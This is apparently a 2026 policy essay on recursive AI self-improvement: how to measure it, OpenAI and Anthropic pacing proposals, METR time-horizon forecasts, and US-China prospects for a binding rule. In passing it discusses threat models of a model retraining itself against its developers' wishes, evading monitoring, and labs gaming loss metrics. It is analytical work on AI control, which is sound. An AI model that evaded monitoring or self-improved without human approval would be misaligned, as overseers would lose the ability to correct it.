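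An experiment can separate AI's contribution from other factors. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to make the script as fast as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the model caused the difference. But the pilot used a single task that a computer can score, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. Repeating the experiment on harder tasks with every new model would provide one of the best available signs of whether the line had been crossed.

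Another way to measure speed is to track how fast pretraining loss falls. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the loss is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they are better able to understand and monitor AI.

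Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

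Another drawback is that developers can change the loss by adjusting the training or the test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model built never to write the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but could miss subtler ones.

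Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because it would slow development and companies could improve it later. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems right, since a company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

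### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

Measures of AI progress already differ on how close the industry is to OpenAI's Critical level. One way to reach that level is for progress to run at five times its 2024 pace for several months. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling at seven times its old rate for about nine months, but METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been improving only about twice as fast as before. The loss figure doesn't mean that OpenAI has reached the Critical level, because the criterion concerns a whole generation of improvement that a model brings about. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how to measure a generation, so whether OpenAI has reached the level could depend heavily on the measure it chooses.

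This vagueness is one of the main complaints in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The post points out that even the best-measured trend, the efficiency of pretraining, has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three, so a fivefold acceleration lasting a few months could be hard to distinguish from an error in the old baseline. The alternative criterion, a superhuman research agent, also has no test, and the critic thinks it would trigger only after the dangerous ability had arrived.

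The other main complaint is about delay. If "several months" means six, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months before the sign counts, even if the pace jumps straight to fivefold. If the pace instead climbed steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, that year would add another 36 months' worth, for a total of five and a half years of progress in a year and a half.

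The critic's alternative is to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. Since METR measures working time, two months is about 333 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. From 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the wait is

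$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{333}{27}\right) \approx 13 \text{ months}.$$

If the trend continues unchanged and the 27-hour figure is accurate, the halt would come in late December 2027, counting from 20 November 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different ways of analysing METR's data. The horizons themselves are much less certain. If METR's estimates of human working time were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

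| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings needed | Two-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figure is accurate | 27 hours | 3.6 | December 2027 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times as long | 62 hours | 2.4 | August 2027 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 4.8 | About May 2028 |

If "two months" meant every hour on the calendar, about 1,460, the first date would move to August 2028, so a rule that used this measure would have to define "two months". Companies also have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones, so the leading laboratory could reach two months well before METR's public chart showed it.

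The alternative has practical problems too. METR compares models with people, and having three people attempt each of twenty two-month tasks would take ten person-years, so METR would probably have to estimate most of the human times. Whether a company had to stop would then depend on those estimates. A model might also reach two months on programming tasks while its ideas for new research were still useless.

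The best defence of OpenAI's threshold is that it measures the result people fear, whereas the time horizon measures an ability that may not produce it. A halt is expensive, so it should require strong evidence. A threshold of twice the old pace, with no test of the cause, might have stopped development in 2024 because of a new training method. A fivefold pace that lasts for months is much less likely to be a temporary jump or a measurement error. OpenAI also has earlier protections at its High level, and the Critical level applies immediately if the company recognises a superhuman research agent.

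This defence justifies a high threshold better than it justifies the wait. If research were five times as fast, waiting six months for more certainty would be very risky, because the models would change so much in that time. OpenAI could keep the fivefold standard but act when it expects research to reach that pace. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold already works this way, since it applies when the company observes or expects the faster pace. OpenAI could also use the two-month horizon to trigger an outside review, which would be easier to justify than a halt based on a single benchmark.

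### When one gain produces a larger one

Neither fivefold speed nor a two-month horizon would show that self-improvement had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explains why. In its model, the reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after the whole process of testing ideas and building them into a new model. The quantity $\sigma$ is how much harder the same gain makes it to find the next improvement.

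Suppose one step in ability could make research 30% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because staff can't review and test everything. The same step makes further progress 10% harder. Then $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 0.5 \times 0.30 / 0.10 = 1.5$. In a simplified version where each generation multiplies an extra gain by $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, 10 extra points of ability lead to 15 in the next generation, then 22.5, then about 34. If reviewers are busier and only 30% of the benefit survives, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ falls to 0.9, even though the AI is just as good at research. The extra 10 points then lead to 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3, and keep shrinking toward zero.

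Progress can therefore be fast without being self-amplifying. In the basic model, a company that doubles its computing power moves faster but leaves $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ unchanged. A company can also cross the threshold while progress still looks ordinary, because an $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ just above one has little effect at first. It can even do so with people still involved, as long as they test and use the AI's ideas efficiently. A red line based on speed or full automation therefore doesn't match this threshold well.

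The length of each generation limits how fast amplification can go. When research is very fast, an extra gain with $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 1.5$ doubles in about 1.7 generations, which is ten months if a generation takes six months and five if it takes three. Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model for research would lengthen each generation, which would slow amplification but not necessarily bring $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ below one. Amplification can also end by itself. As a line of research approaches its limits, $\sigma$ rises and eventually each gain leads to a smaller one, at least until someone discovers a new approach.

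Two laboratories can cross the threshold together even if neither does alone. Suppose each laboratory's own number is 0.7, and the other's papers, software and former staff add 0.4. If both gain 10 points in one round, each gains 11 in the next, 7 from its own earlier work and 4 from the other's, so their combined number is 1.1. Inspectors who examined either laboratory separately would find nothing self-amplifying. The same could happen across borders, since American and Chinese developers read each other's papers and can download many of the same models.

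Nobody has yet measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ across successive generations of frontier models, or how much one laboratory's gains help another. Companies know roughly how long their own development cycles take. METR's experiment with the training script provides weak evidence about $a$, from only one task and two models. To estimate $\chi$, a company would have to trace how many of its AI's discoveries reached the next model and what they contributed. Measuring $\sigma$ may be hardest, because AI keeps changing how hard research is while researchers try to measure it.

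The evidence suggests stronger feedback but doesn't settle whether the number is above one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. On the second, a roughly twofold acceleration without faster growth in computing rules out the strictest views of computing as a bottleneck, though shortages could still become serious later. Davidson changed his view of the third only slightly, and thinks an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks people could not handle.

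### What AI researchers would look for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

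In interviews, seventeen researchers described a similar sequence of milestones. AI first becomes very good at coding and speeds up everyone's research. It then handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction, and finally carries out complete cycles of research. In four of the interviews, researchers also proposed tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, from the one or two hours it could manage then to projects of more than forty hours. If the growth METR measures continues at its current rate, public models would pass forty hours around January 2027. But those researchers meant research projects that an AI completes by itself, which are harder than programming tasks with checkable answers.

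Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that explosive growth would follow. Participants also disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, and some thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost everyone favoured more transparency. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is closer to a capability threshold than to an absolute ban, so the participants might have divided differently over the IDAIS clause. Like the Global Call, the paper quotes that clause without the words "and assistance".

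The study shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many came from personal networks or had published on self-improvement. The interviews also took place before METR found a doubling at Anthropic. The case for transparency has become stronger since then. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use, and outsiders can't test unreleased models.

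### What could someone in another country see?

The time horizon is the only one of the signs that an outsider could measure without the developer's help. A researcher in Beijing could measure it for any American model accessible from there, and a researcher in Berkeley could download many of China's strongest models and do the same. But outsiders could measure only released models, which is a serious gap. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the recent trend as one jump, with no general acceleration. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation untenable.

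Foreigners would have to rely on what companies publish to estimate the share of research that AI does. They could compare the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves, but not the numbers, because each company tests its models on its own code. Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might not settle the matter. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A Chinese official would have to trust an American company's evaluator on a judgement that the evaluator itself found difficult. Americans would know even less about Chinese laboratories, for which no comparable assessment has appeared. Shanghai AI Laboratory's public tests check whether AI goes wrong as it changes itself, not how much of the research it does.

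Computing power is easier to observe because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is becoming a weaker sign. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. A commenter pointed out in reply that the disclosure covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest. The worry is still reasonable, because better algorithms let a company do more with unmonitored computers.

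A data centre running an automated research programme looks much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses, and that independent auditors verify the figures. A foreign government could then tell whether a company was putting more resources into making AI better, but not whether AI or people were directing the work, or whether anybody had approved it. Only someone with access to the laboratory's records and staff could find that out.

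## Would Washington and Beijing accept a binding rule?

Only an agreement between governments could give foreign inspectors that kind of access to a laboratory. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Self-improvement does not appear in the official Chinese records of the last two meetings, or in the American statements that news organisations reported. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in military decisions. A binding rule on self-improvement would require much more, because each country would have to restrict a technology that could keep it ahead or help it catch up.

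### What Trump and Xi have said to each other

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under Trump's administration. They also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). American specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve, judging by DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

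On the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington in September, Trump said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi proposed more dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, joint work against misuse, and continued human control of the technology. Xi also said the two countries should build on their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

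Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A laboratory losing track of a model that was retraining itself would be an obvious reason to use the channel, but a duty to report such an accident would not stop anyone from starting the process that led to it.

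Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

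Xinhua's record of the Shenzhen meeting contains one sentence from Xi about AI, in which he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). According to the same record, Trump suggested cooperating on agriculture, energy and super intelligence. The record contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions.

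Trump and Bessent didn't necessarily invent the understanding, since Chinese records of such meetings are short and officials may not want to publish something they have yet to work out. But the two governments had already given different accounts of a smaller matter. In September the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua used the new term when reporting Trump's words and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's. Without clear evidence that they agree on a name, the two sides may well have a looser understanding than "joint guardrails" suggests.

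### Positions in the United States

Trump's administration wants few limits on AI companies. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Xi, by contrast, called for human control of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). At the launch of a government website, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

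Bessent's explanation to CNBC helps explain why the administration rejected regulation one day and announced joint guardrails the next. He said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration may therefore accept limits on how governments use AI while rejecting limits on how companies develop it. A ban on recursive self-improvement would limit development, so the military agreement is weak evidence that the administration would support such a ban.

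Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

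Casar's narrower ban would be a better starting point for talks with China. Pausing all advanced development would mean giving up most of what the two countries compete over, whereas banning one way of building models would leave the rest of the industry alone. But an American law would bind only those under American jurisdiction, and its opponents would ask why the United States should stop first. Supporters could reply that a country that has restrained its own companies has more credibility when it asks others to do the same. The bill would also need the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation, or enough votes to override a veto.

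Anthropic has called for an agreement among rivals. In its June report *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that slowing the technology to gain time "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. It added that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to take part. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein describes this as a proposal for arms control. He thinks Anthropic was right to issue the warning but understated both the dangers and the difficulty of controlling them.

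Anthropic's offer is conditional, since it did not promise to stop if others continued, and a company can't sign a treaty. Its call is still useful evidence for a government considering a rule, because one of the companies with the most to lose has said it would welcome a slowdown that also bound its competitors. A Chinese reader might be less impressed, because a pause that froze every laboratory at its current position would leave Anthropic near the front.

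The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is much weaker than a binding rule. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China are unlikely to sign a ban soon if they will not sign a text this mild, although either might have stayed out because it dislikes the host or the forum.

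### When would each side hold back?

In Conitzer's game, a player who starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage $r$ to both players. The game shows what the two governments would have to believe for restraint to last, where $r$ is how dangerous a government thinks the process is compared with what it hopes to gain.

If $r$ is only 1/4, both players start and each gets 1/2, so neither wants a rule. Officials who think the warnings are hype are in this position. The table gives one country's results in three more worrying cases, and its rival faces the same numbers.

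| | $r = 3/4$, damage adds up | $r = 3/2$, damage adds up | $r = 3/2$, damage is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country starts | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Both start | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Best choice | Start, whatever the rival does | Hold back, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does |

With $r = 3/4$, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country gains by starting even if it fully trusts the other, so friendly summits can't solve the problem. A rule would help both countries, but only with inspections and penalties strong enough that each would expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

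With $r = 3/2$ and additive damage, each country holds back out of self-interest, because starting would do it more harm than good even if its rival had already started. Restraint is therefore stable without a treaty, and a government that believed these numbers could announce a ban immediately.

When the damage is all or nothing, a country that expects its rival to start does better by starting too, so two countries that both fear self-improvement could still race to it. Starting has a payoff of −1/2 whatever the rival does. If the chance that the rival starts is $p$, holding back has an average payoff of $-\frac{3}{2}p$, which is better only when $p$ is below one third. With $r = 3$, holding back is better as long as $p$ is below two thirds. Greater fear therefore keeps holding back the better choice at higher levels of suspicion.

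Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that might be made of extremely flammable material. Each would gladly give up candles if they lived there alone, but expects the other to light some, which would put the house at risk anyway. He thinks habit could lead people into this absurd situation if the candles used to be small and harmless. AI companies have likewise spent years pushing ahead with systems that posed much less danger, so everyone expects them to push ahead with this one.

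Conitzer's game leaves out officials' particular fear of being the only ones without a programme. He sets the benefit of a rival's programme at zero and says another number would not affect the argument. That is correct if the rival's success harms a country equally whether or not it has its own programme. Suppose instead that being left behind lowers a country's payoff by an extra 1. In the middle column, holding back while the rival starts then gives −5/2, which is worse than the −2 from both starting. Restraint is no longer the best choice in every case, so each country again has to guess what the other will do.

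The two governments may also disagree about $r$. At the October event where Conitzer's working group listed conditions for going ahead, one person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others proposed very different conditions, and Conitzer thinks they did so because they were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind an AI that is far better at hacking and mathematics but stays inside computers. Others imagined one that runs factories and robots, or one whose reasons people could no longer understand. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to agree more closely than these participants, who all worried about the same thing.

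One confident government is enough to end restraint on both sides. If the damage is all or nothing and American officials believe $r$ is 3/4, they will start whatever China does. Chinese officials who believe $r$ is 3/2 would prefer that nobody started, but because they expect the Americans to start, their best choice is to start too.

### Why a rule might be within reach

Leaders on both sides have said they fear losing control of AI. Xi raised human control with Trump in September and November. In the same two months, TC260's Framework 3.0 called for vigilance about AI that improves itself, and the Party journal Qiushi warned about human survival. Trump has been less consistent, but the title of jacquesthibs' post quotes him saying "it may be too super" about superintelligence. Officials in each country can therefore propose a limit without first persuading the other side that there is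 any danger.

The Communist Party also has reasons of its own to fear AI it cannot control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, introduces a translated article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, and argues that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its hold on politics. A party that tolerates no independent centre of power would have little reason to welcome a model that chose its own successor's goals. The threat would be just as serious if a Chinese company had built the model. The Party could have this motive without trusting Americans or caring about the same risks as Western safety researchers.

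The military understanding is a useful precedent, if Bessent described it accurately. "No major military operation without a human being involved" is much like "no AI trains its successor without human approval", since both allow the technology but leave a decision to people. Bessent's argument that the military rule is separate from competition could also apply to a ban on *unapproved* self-improvement, because no government gains from a model that retrains itself against its developer's wishes.

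There is also less evidence that China would refuse to slow down than many Americans assume. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't do so because China won't. Many of the people who told him this had first said that they were not experts on China. In the all-or-nothing game, the argument is valid if the claim about China is right, but the claim can be self-fulfilling. If Chinese officials say the same about America, both countries may start racing even though both would have preferred to wait.

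Better information could then change what they do, even without a treaty. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suggests a modest aim for the talks, that each side see what the other fears and how it is responding. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China will start. With $r = 3/2$ and all-or-nothing damage, they would start too. If the talks convinced them that the chance was 25%, they would hold back. The dialogue and the incident channel give the two governments somewhere to have this conversation. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think the two countries have plenty to talk about, though they don't believe either is ready to slow down.

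The Party's fear is the most convincing part of this case, but it supports a narrower rule than many scientists want. If the Party is afraid of AI that it can't command, it has reason to forbid unapproved self-improvement at home whatever the United States does, but much less reason to forbid a programme that its own officials have approved and believe they can supervise. The two countries need an agreement mainly for approved programmes, since those are the ones a government might start because it fears its rival.

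### Why it might not be

A rule that slowed automated research would reduce the leading country's advantage and could keep the other country in second place. American officials treat their lead as a matter of security. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. An official who believes this may see little reason to accept limits in exchange for Chinese promises.

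The trailing country has the opposite problem. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. Conitzer's game assumes that mutual restraint gives both players 0, but for China it might mean accepting a lasting disadvantage. Suppose Chinese officials value mutual restraint at −1 and believe $r$ is 3/2. Even if they were certain that the United States would hold back, they would prefer to start alone, because that would give China −1/2 instead of −1. They would agree only if the deal also improved China's position enough to raise the value of restraint above −1/2, or if they came to think self-improvement was much more dangerous.

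Chinese commentators also suspect that safety rules are a way to hold China back. Thorbecke reports that before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi's remark to Trump about not guarding against each other is a milder version of the same complaint. Chinese state media and commentators also said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries in July.

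A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants China to slow down while using its own best models for espionage. The United States has justified limits on Chinese companies by citing national security, and a ban on automated research would most hurt a country that hopes to make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. The companies asking for restraint are not neutral either. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". In the same month that Anthropic called for international cooperation, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models.

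Americans have their own reasons for distrust. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said people were using them in cyberattacks. A Chinese promise would also be hard to check. Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the race could take humanity "off a cliff", but the warning gives neither side a reason to trust the other.

Those who want a deal also disagree about how to get one. Thorbecke wants to keep the safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side uses existential risks as leverage. Salib thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get China to agree to a mutual deal. Chip controls would be an obvious tool for this, as would an offer to lift some of them in return.

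Thorbecke's approach seems better for exchanging information, because officials will say little about what frightens them if they expect the other side to use it in a negotiation over tariffs. But that approach would not be enough for a binding limit on approved programmes, because a country that expects to stay second needs something in return. Salib's approach could provide that, but it risks confirming Yuyuan Tantian's warning. Chinese officials who already think safety is a pretext for containment would have an American threat to cite as proof.

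Neither government currently appears willing to accept a rule that would restrain its own approved research. A joint statement against unapproved self-improvement is much more realistic, since it would require little of either side and fits what Xi has said about human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.
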